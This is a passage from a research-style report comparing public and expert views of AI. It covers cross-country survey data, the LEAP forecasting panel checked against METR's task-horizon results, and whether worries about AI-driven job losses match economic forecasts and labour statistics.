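Britain is in the upper middle, at 39% mainly concerned, 11 points below the United States. More recent British surveys use other questions. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports on a June 2026 survey of 2,055 adults, in which 29% felt positive about AI, compared with 51% for wind turbines and 63% for the National Health Service. RAi UK (2026), a research programme on responsible AI, describes the survey as showing that people "are becoming more cautious". That may be right, but a single survey can establish a trend only through people's memories of what they used to think. King's College London's *AI and the Future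 of Work* (2026) is the first wave of a tracker that could eventually show a trend. The best-designed British work asks about specific uses of AI, such as facial recognition, rather than AI in general, so respondents are at least all thinking about the same thing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, has run two waves of such a survey with random samples, asking about the benefits and worries of each use, as Modhvadia explains in *How do people feel about AI?*

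### Why some countries worry more

The usual explanation for differences between countries is income. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI?* finds that people in richer countries are consistently more pessimistic about AI. In the Ipsos data it uses, respondents in every country with an income below about $36,000 a head expected, on balance, more benefits than drawbacks. It reports three possible reasons. People in poorer countries may see AI as a chance to catch up, and people in richer ones as a threat to what they have. People in rich countries may also know more about the dangers. And AI that can write and analyse threatens office jobs, which are more common in rich countries.

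Income explains much less of the worry in Pew's data. The median share of people who are mainly concerned is 31% in the nine middle-income countries and 36% in the sixteen high-income ones. Leaving out people who didn't answer shrinks that gap from five points to about four. Among the high-income countries alone, the range is 34 points, from South Korea to the United States and Italy. Even the small gap between the two groups is hard to interpret, because Pew interviewed people face to face in all nine middle-income countries but in only one high-income country, Israel, which makes the effect of income hard to separate from the effect of the interview method.

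Sampling may partly explain why the link with income looks stronger elsewhere. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach younger, more urban and better-educated people, a bias Stanford HAI warns of in a 47-country survey of employees by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. In Pew's face-to-face and telephone surveys, young and educated people are generally less worried. An online poll in Nigeria could therefore overstate how hopeful Nigerians are. The Melbourne researchers say the differences between countries remain after adjusting for age and education, so sampling is unlikely to explain everything.

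How much people have heard about AI only weakly explains why concern varies between countries. People in richer countries have heard more, and Poushter and colleagues find a correlation of 0.81 between national income and the share who have heard a lot. But the correlation between that share and the share who are mainly concerned is only about 0.36, calculated from their figures for 25 countries. Japan and Germany have some of the highest shares who have heard a lot but below-average concern, while Brazil has a low share and high concern. Within many of the countries, people who have heard a lot about AI are more likely than others to be excited about it.

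The explanation based on office jobs fits East Asia poorly. Japan and South Korea are rich and have many office workers, yet most people there told Ipsos that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated, while two-thirds of Americans and Canadians expected the reverse. Expectations about jobs may matter a good deal, but national income doesn't predict them.

Trust in government fits the differences in concern between countries better. Across Pew's 25 countries, the share of people who trust their own country to regulate AI effectively has a correlation of about −0.5 with the share who are mainly concerned. In Greece, where trust is lowest (22%), 47% are mainly concerned, compared with 19% in India, where trust is highest (89%). Trust would also help explain Singapore, which Economics Observatory treats as an exception because it is both wealthy and optimistic. In the Ipsos data, 81% of Singaporeans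 trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the highest share of any country surveyed, while the United States has the lowest at 31%.

Even so, a correlation of −0.5 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between countries, and some countries clearly don't fit the pattern. Australians and Canadians mostly trust their governments on AI but are still worried. The Japanese are almost evenly split (41% trust their government and 39% don't) but are fairly relaxed. In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were excited about AI were more likely than worried people to trust their country to regulate it. It isn't clear whether trusting the regulator makes people less worried, or whether people who already like AI expect fewer problems with regulating it.

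## Have experts or the public judged AI progress better?

Only a few forecasts about AI can be checked so far. They suggest that experts have judged the speed of progress better than the public has, but that both groups underestimated it.

Most of this evidence comes from LEAP, the panel in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs it roughly once a month.

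### Who takes part in LEAP

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. The institute looked for the people policymakers would be most likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies, and policy specialists. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys.

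Not all of LEAP's experts answer every survey, and many do not build AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts: 97 from policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 from industry. More than half were policy staff or economists, some of whom may have no more technical training in AI than a well-read member of the public.

The roughly 60 superforecasters qualified on their forecasting records. Most finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. The questions in both were mainly about geopolitics, so the superforecasters have shown that they are good at forecasting but not that they know much about AI.

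The public group has about 1,400 members. Most had already taken part in earlier research and had been unusually engaged in it. Choosing such people makes sense for a long monthly survey that asks for probabilities, because bored respondents would give unreliable answers. The institute weights the answers to match the American population, but people who enjoy making forecasts about subjects like mathematics are still unusual among people of their age and occupation.

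In the first three waves, in 2025, experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions. The median expert thought AI would score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the median member of the public said 50%. To check whether careless or confused answers could explain the gap, Murphy and colleagues split the public into a more accurate half and a less accurate half, based on people's results in other forecasting studies. Neither half consistently expected more progress than the other.

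### The forecasts of spring 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The wave repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Respondents answered on a ten-point scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Credit cards are a 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10.

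| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact by 2040, asked in 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Expected impact by 2040, asked in 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task AI does with 80% success by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

Each person divided 100% among the levels, and the expected impact is the average level, weighted by those probabilities. Someone who split their answer evenly between 7 and 9 would get an 8, the same as someone who was certain of 8. The averages hide a lot of uncertainty. The experts, for example, put 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10.

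The first two rows compare people who answered both times, so new recruits can't have caused the change. Superforecasters raised their estimate by 0.39 points, experts by 0.20 and the public by only 0.07. The gap between superforecasters and the public doubled in nine months, from 0.32 to 0.64. The public started with the lowest estimate and hardly moved during a period of rapid progress, which looks like slow updating. But a small change is not a mistake in itself, because nobody knows yet what the right answer for 2040 is.

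### Checking the forecasts against METR's results

The last two rows of the table are easier to check, because they refer to a test that METR, a nonprofit, runs on new AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of them to find out how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the results, which usually slopes down because models fail more often at tasks that take people longer. In its simplest form the curve is:

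Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the formula gives 0.8, which is h × (1/4)^(1/b). If b is two-thirds, for example, the 80% horizon is an eighth of the 50% horizon. Both horizons describe how difficult the tasks are for people, and the AI usually finishes them much faster.

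When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April, the longest recorded 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was within 10% of the experts' median forecast.

METR released a new set of tests on 20 November, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can manage is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no success rate, but the one-week figure is probably METR's usual 50% horizon, the length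 of task that a model completes half the time. To compare it with LEAP's forecasts, we need to convert it to an 80% success rate.

There are two rough ways to estimate the 80% horizon. The first uses the ratio between the longest 50% horizon in March, about 12 hours, and the best 80% horizon in April, 1.5 hours. If that eight-to-one ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of one 40-hour week means an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. The second uses figures from the writer and investor Ramez Naam, who thinks METR's charts mislead people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's 80% horizon with internal company data, and multiplying his ratios back gives about 9 hours for OpenAI's model and 6 for Google's.

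So by November the 80% horizon was probably between 5 and 9 hours. None of these numbers was measured directly, but all are well above the 3 to 3.5 hours that the three groups expected by the end of the year. The horizon was close to eight hours and may already have passed it. The median superforecaster expected it to reach eight hours in 2028 and the median expert in 2030. The public expected this in 2037, which looks like the least accurate of the three forecasts.

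The public's two forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Its forecast of 3 hours for the end of 2026 was almost the same as the experts', but reaching 8 hours in 2037 would then take only 1.4 doublings in about ten years, or one every seven years. The implied doubling time is about three years for the experts and a little over one year for the superforecasters. At the time, the horizon was doubling about every four months. Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent, but gaps this large suggest that all three groups expected a sharp slowdown, and the public expected something close to a halt. The 2026 forecasts may be so similar because everyone started from the same recent figure of 1.5 hours.

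Specialists made the same mistake. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called that forecast "much too conservative" because a new model had raised the horizon from about 5 hours to about 12. METR's 95% range for that model was 5.3 to 66 hours, so she didn't take the exact number literally. If the working week in November is a 50% horizon, it is at the top of the range she had thought likely.

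### Doubts about the yardstick

METR's horizon has known faults as a measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A model's horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with far less improvement than it would need to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This matters when extrapolating from the early years of the chart, but less for LEAP's questions, which deal with tasks of several hours. In that range, Fithian finds that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take.

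Long tasks bring another problem. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and according to Faisal, most of the human times in the new set of tests are estimates. Estimated times are a weak basis for saying that a model can do a week's work.

The most serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real jobs. The original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. The November update added tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design evaluations and found none of them useful. Faisal gives Naam's time horizons for real work inside the companies, which at 80% success are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research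 group Epoch AI tested six models on some of its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

An answer of 2037 still looks far too late for LEAP's question, which was about METR's benchmark. But if a member of the public had an ordinary office in mind and was guessing when a company could give an AI a whole day's messy work and rely on the result, 2037 is much harder to dismiss.

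### The Millennium Prize forecast

One of LEAP's long-range questions already has a clear answer. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had since solved only one. The median expert said 60%. A quarter of the experts said more than 81%, and another quarter said less than 30%.

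On 8 September 2026, about a year after the survey, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. A mathematician disputes who deserves credit for the method, but the forecast required only substantial help from AI.

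A Brier score is the average of a forecaster's squared errors. On this question, the median expert's squared error is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. An expert who forecast 81% would get about 0.04, and one who forecast 30% would get 0.49.

We can learn very little from these scores about whether the experts are well calibrated. A 60% forecast is compatible with either result, and asking 277 people doesn't help, because they all forecast the same event.

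A single event can be stronger evidence against an extreme forecast. Anyone who gave this event a 1% chance, when the median expert gave it 60%, should now be much less confident in the reasoning behind their forecast.

The date is more informative than the result. If the chance is the same every year, a probability p over fifteen years implies a yearly chance of

1 − (1 − p)^(1/15)

The median expert's forecast of 60% works out to about 6% a year. A forecast of 81% works out to about 10% a year, and one of 30% to about 2%. So a solution within a year was a surprise even to the optimists. Most of them presumably expected the chance to rise as AI improved, which would make such an early solution even more surprising. But LEAP asked about 2040, not the first year, so these annual figures depend on an assumption about timing that no expert endorsed.

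Early results also favour whoever expected fast progress. A forecast that something will happen by 2040 can come true in 2026 but can't fail until 2040, so the first questions to resolve are the ones where AI moved quickly. Questions with short, fixed deadlines, such as METR's horizon at the end of 2026, avoid this problem because they resolve on the same day whatever the outcome.

The institute doesn't appear to have published accuracy scores for LEAP's three groups yet. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) announced the first accuracy results from an older tournament on threats to humanity, held in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. These results can help show whether experts or skilled generalists predict better, but they don't cover the public, so they can't show how the public compares with either group.

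### The question LEAP had to correct

The first version of the LEAP paper misdescribed one of the survey's most quoted numbers. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. The paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, which came closest to what some AI company leaders were predicting. But LEAP had asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030.

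A critic who writes under the name titotal explained why this matters. Suppose an expert sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. She thinks that 90% of the panel would recognise it if it came, and that 15% would say "rapid" even if it didn't. Her best forecast of the panel's answer is then

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%

She would write 30% although she believes 20%, and a reader of the first version would have taken 30% as her belief. Some respondents probably didn't do this calculation and just gave their own probability. One superforecaster admitted misreading the question that way. So the answers mix at least two quantities, and nobody can now separate them.

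The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the paper and its own online post introducing the panel. The paper now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, a co-author, added that each of the paper's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence.

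Questions that can be scored are valuable, but a survey of experts' beliefs should also include questions about those beliefs, and titotal suggests using both kinds. The mistake leaves the gap between experts and the public mostly intact, because nobody had to predict a vote to answer the questions about test scores or METR's horizon. The finding that experts expect slower progress than company leaders also has other support. In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that beats nine out of ten professionals at almost every kind of non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement around 2050 if it came. Company leaders had been talking about 2026 to 2029.

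The critic who first spotted the problem also raised an objection that the correction didn't address. Even the slow scenario had robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030. To someone who doubts that, all three scenarios are too fast, and reading them could make respondents think faster progress is normal.

### Why experts are more hopeful

Experts and the public also disagree about whether AI will be good for people, which is a separate question from how fast it will progress. A Pew survey published in April 2025 compared the views of more than 5,000 American adults with those of more than 1,000 US-based experts who had published on AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports that the experts were significantly more optimistic, particularly about medical care, the economy and education.

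LEAP found the same in the spring of 2026, when it asked about AI's effects on the United States over the next twenty years:

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

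The real gap is probably wider than the first row shows. In the Annenberg centre's random sample, only 18% expected a positive impact. Part of the difference is probably because that survey offered a middle answer, but LEAP's unusually engaged volunteers may also be more hopeful than other Americans.

Experts do seem to know more than the public about how fast AI is advancing, as the METR results show, but that may not be why they expect better results. Someone can know that AI will soon do a day's programming without knowing whether the programmer's life will improve. And among LEAP's public participants, better forecasters didn't expect more progress than weaker ones, so a lack of general forecasting skill is unlikely to be the main reason the public expects less progress than experts do.

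The less flattering explanation is that experts gain more from AI. AI specialists are often very well paid, and better AI helps their careers. Loakman and Lin raise this possibility in their survey of 76 AI professionals in academia and industry and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. In the survey, 31% of the professionals said companies should be allowed to train AI on copyrighted work without the owner's consent, compared with 4% of the public. That gap is consistent with self-interest, since the professionals have something to gain, but 64% of them were against it, which would be strange if self-interest decided their answers. Loakman and Lin recruited people through mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the percentages may not hold for either group as a whole.

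Superforecasters are the best test of whether the experts' careers explain their optimism, because LEAP chose them for their forecasting record and not for any job in AI. If careers were the explanation, superforecasters should have been closer to the public, but they were more optimistic than the experts. LEAP's first three waves also found only small differences between the forecasts of people in industry and those of economists, computer scientists and policy staff, though those forecasts were mostly about how fast AI would progress and spread. And two-thirds of the experts said AI will damage people's relationships, which they would be unlikely to say if they were simply promoting their field.

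A broader version of the argument is still plausible. Superforecasters may well be more educated and better off than the average American, and people who have benefited from earlier technologies may expect to benefit from the next one. Self-selection could also matter, since someone who thinks AI is bad for the world is less likely to spend a career on it. Knowledge probably explains some of the disagreement about the speed of AI progress, but neither knowledge nor a career in AI explains the gap in optimism very well.

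### Underestimating AI and disliking its effects

LEAP's public participants expect less from AI than its experts do, and they are also less hopeful about it. These results suggest the opposite of the common view that worried members of the public overestimate AI's power because of films.

Someone can underestimate what AI can do and still be pessimistic about how it will affect them. Imagine a receptionist who thinks AI will need another ten years to do a full day's skilled work, but who has already lost half her hours to a mediocre AI phone system that her customers hate. An engineer, meanwhile, might expect AI to overtake him at everything by 2028 and look forward to the cures it finds. To find out which of them judges AI better, we would have to ask about its capabilities and its effects separately.

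When LEAP asked about harm directly, experts expected more of it than the public did. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that AI causes an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters are more hopeful than the public about AI's overall impact, but they see about twice the chance of such an event. Both views follow from thinking that AI will be powerful, because a more powerful technology can do more good and more damage.

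Forecasters can expect AI to become very powerful without expecting it to make people much happier. In the next survey wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, ten years more than if it is slow. But forecasters expected average life satisfaction worldwide, now 5.44 out of 10, to be only about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040, however fast AI advances.

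Learning more about AI will therefore not necessarily calm people who underestimate it. If the receptionist changed her estimate from 2037 to 2028, she would have a more accurate view of AI's abilities and good reason to worry more about her remaining hours.

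## Is worry about jobs in proportion to the evidence?

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. In June 2026, 71% told Pew Research Center that it would lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. When Gallup asked about the next ten years, 79% expected fewer jobs, up from 73% in 2025. Pew's figure may be lower, despite the longer period, because Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 14% did. Of those who gave a definite answer, 83% expected fewer jobs.

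Workers are much less worried about their own jobs. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked employed Americans how concerned they were that AI may make their job obsolete. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 24% in 2023, 21% in 2025 and 30% in March 2026. In the 2026 survey, 48% of workers weren't concerned at all, although 70% of all adults thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities.

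The British answers are similar. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports an April survey of 2,000 adults, in which 57% thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates and lead to widespread unemployment. Among workers, 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses, but only 38% were worried about losing their own job to AI, and 55% were not.

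### Why people worry less about their own job

These answers can all be reasonable at once. If AI eliminates one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs will be right, and so will the 90% of workers who thought their own job would survive.

A contradiction would show up only if people gave probabilities. For their estimates to be consistent, the average chance workers give of losing their own jobs must equal the share of those jobs they expect to disappear. If all 100 people in an office agree that 30 of them will lose their jobs to AI, but each puts their own chance at 10%, their personal estimates add up to only 10 losses. Either the 30 is too high or most of them are too optimistic about their own jobs, which psychologists call optimism bias. The polls can't detect this bias because they measure how concerned people are about their own jobs, not how likely they think they are to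 lose them.

People who have jobs also have good reasons to worry less about their own than about jobs in general. Employers can shrink a profession by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone already in it. A 58-year-old accountant might expect her firm to stop taking trainees but also expect to retire before anyone replaces her. Quinnipiac put its question about obsolete jobs only to people in work, so it left out the school leavers and job seekers who would be hurt most if hiring fell sharply.

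Bias probably still accounts for part of the gap on jobs, because people seem to think of themselves as generally less vulnerable than others. King's College London found the same gap on a subject where having a job gives no protection: 60% thought AI had harmed other people's ability to think, but only 27% thought it had harmed their own. Eom and colleagues' American respondents also rated AI's risk to society well above the risk to themselves.

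### What economists and the public forecast

"Fewer jobs" could mean a thousand fewer or fifty million fewer, so researchers have to ask people for numbers to learn how large a loss they expect. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for numbers in a survey run between October 2025 and February 2026, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and about 400 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

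Everyone forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first taking everything into account and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

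The main measure of work was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It falls when people give up looking for work, whereas the unemployment rate can also fall but look like an improvement, because it no longer counts them. Participation was 61.9% in October 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The table gives each group's median forecasts.

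| Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 62.0% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The public's forecasts are milder than the economists' in every column. When Karger and colleagues asked for a number, the typical member of the public expected labor force participation to fall by about two percentage points in 24 years. So the polls in which seven or eight out of ten Americans expect fewer jobs are not good evidence that people expect a collapse.

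That comparison has several weaknesses. Participation also depends on how fast the population ages, which economists know more about, so the public's higher figures may partly reflect their weaker knowledge of demography. The survey also supplied historical data, which would have steered people away from wild guesses they might make in a phone poll. As in LEAP, the volunteers from the public are unlikely to be typical, and the experts may not be either, since only 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues invited finished the survey.

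### How much of the decline is due to AI

An ageing population would lower participation even without AI. To separate the two causes, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts for 2050 in the rapid and slow scenarios, starting from a rate of 62%:

Fall with rapid progress: 62 − 55.0 = 7.0 points

Fall with slow progress: 62 − 59.2 = 2.8 points

Difference: 4.2 points, or 60% of the larger fall

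The United States has about 270 million adults, so 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people. Because the method is crude, the paper rounds this to 10 million lost jobs and attributes "roughly half" of the decline to AI. The slow scenario also includes a good deal of AI, so AI's true share of the decline could be higher.

The 10 million figure applies only if progress is rapid. The economists gave that scenario an average of 14%, which is not quite a probability of rapid progress, because the survey asked which scenario a panel of experts would choose. The same wording caused problems in LEAP. The median economist's overall forecast for 2050 was only 0.9 points below the slow scenario, or about 2.4 million people.

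Even a labour force participation rate of 58.3% doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs than today. The labour force had 170.7 million people in October, and 58.3% of the adult population would exceed that in 2050 if the population grew by more than about 6%. Someone who tells Pew that AI will lead to fewer jobs may mean fewer than there would have been without AI, which the median economist also expects, or fewer than there are now, which is a much stronger claim.

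The British expectation of "widespread unemployment" is harder to reconcile with the economists' forecasts. The economists expected American unemployment to be 5% in both 2030 and 2050, or 6% if AI progress is rapid. The AI experts expected 8% in 2050 if progress is rapid. Although these forecasts are for America, Britons who expect mass unemployment are clearly more pessimistic than most of the specialists in the Chicago study.

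### Milder forecasts, stronger remedies

Karger and colleagues also asked which policies people would support.

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy electricity use by AI | 30.5% | 55.2% |
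| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The public wants more intervention than economists do but forecasts smaller job losses, so exaggerated fears of job losses can't explain the difference. Economists expected a job guarantee to raise workforce participation more than any of the other policies, yet most still didn't support it. A person who would have to live through a layoff may reasonably put more weight on security than an economist thinking about taxes and efficiency. The two groups disagree about values and costs, so the public's preference for stronger protection is not a sign of poor calibration.

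### Jobs lost so far

Nothing in the American figures looks like mass displacement. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though that rate makes the labour market look a little stronger than it is. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell that month as 178,000 people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Employers also cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The labour market is weak, but AI is only one of many possible reasons.

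Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, and the total equals one in every 820 people in today's labour force. The count leaves out jobs lost because companies froze hiring or didn't replace people who left, and it includes any layoffs that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects.

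The number of job cuts attributed to AI varies widely from month to month. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reached a record 38,579 in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts announced that month, but fell to 1,265 in October. An opinion based on the May headlines would have been badly out of date by the autumn.

AI has also created jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Subtracting the layoffs from this figure would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoff figure is a count of announcements and Goldman's is an estimate against a trend. Construction jobs also end when the building is finished, and they go to different people, since a graphic designer who loses her job in Boston is unlikely to become an electrician in Louisiana.

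Losing a job can do lasting damage. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find new work, and that those aged 35 and over are affected most. Workers can therefore have good reason to worry even if they think they will probably keep their jobs.

This evidence refutes one belief, that AI has already put a large part of the workforce out of work. It isn't clear how many people believe this, because most polls are about the future. In the closest poll, by King's College London, 32% of the British public said AI's main effect on jobs at present was replacing workers, and 24% said it was assisting them. Among employers, 12% said replacing and 56% said assisting. But 22% of employers said they had already cut roles or reduced hiring because of AI, so the public is right that AI is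 replacing some workers.

### The dispute over young workers

The best evidence that AI is already hurting some workers comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a revision of a 2025 study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure, which is roughly how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could speed up.

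Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. If exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have 110 young workers for every 100 in 2022. They have 89:

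1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19

Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI is 19% below where it would otherwise have been. The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. Older workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall comes mainly from reduced hiring, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject the AI explanation. They find that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in highly exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since a peak in spring 2022, as *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports. The peak came months before ChatGPT was released. They argue that a general hiring slowdown would produce much the same pattern. Workers leave the 22-to-25 group every year by turning 26, so when companies stop recruiting, the youngest group shrinks first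 even if nobody is targeting juniors.

The sharp rise in interest rates that began in 2022 is an obvious possible explanation for the slowdown. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that rates affect employment generally but don't explain why entry-level hiring in exposed jobs fell so much more. In their revised paper, they add that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

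A bigger problem for the AI explanation is that young workers in exposed industries fell behind by similar amounts in earlier recessions, before AI chatbots were available. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses government records to compare these workers with older workers and other industries. It puts their recent shortfall at about 16%, compared with about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% for that of 2008–09. However, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in both earlier episodes, and this time they apparently haven't.

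Evidence from individual employers is conflicting. Meng and Chen cite an American study in which companies that adopted AI slowed their junior hiring, and a Danish study in which young workers' employment fell no more in workplaces that encouraged AI use than elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys.

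Young people are having more trouble getting into occupations with high exposure to AI. AI is a plausible cause of part of this, but nobody has yet shown how large a part. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Federal Reserve analysis, finds only a slight effect on total unemployment so far.

### Do people worry about the right jobs?

The public is fairly good at judging which workers are most at risk. King's College London found that Britons were particularly worried about entry-level jobs and young people, where the American evidence of harm is strongest. Nearly half knew that entry-level vacancies had fallen since 2022. Graduates were also more likely than other workers to worry about their own job (45% against 34%), which is reasonable if AI mainly threatens office work.

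They know less about how many jobs AI could affect. The median guess was that AI could perform or enhance tasks in the jobs of 35% of British workers, while the International Monetary Fund estimates 70%. Again, people who are worried about AI underestimate how widely it could be used.

Economists and the public disagree most about care and service work, which now accounts for about 46% of the American labour force. If AI progress is rapid, economists expect that share to reach 57% by 2050, because people will move into jobs that are hard to automate. Members of the public surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected it to fall to 42%. Whether this share grows or shrinks matters more to a teenager choosing a career than whether the total number of jobs goes up or down.

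### What present figures can't rule out

Low unemployment in 2026 is weak evidence about unemployment in 2046, because AI still does only a small part of the work in the United States. Surveys cited in *How Much Labour Displacement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) found that employed Americans used generative AI for 4% to 6% of their working hours from late 2024 to mid-2026, and that it saved them around 2% of those hours.

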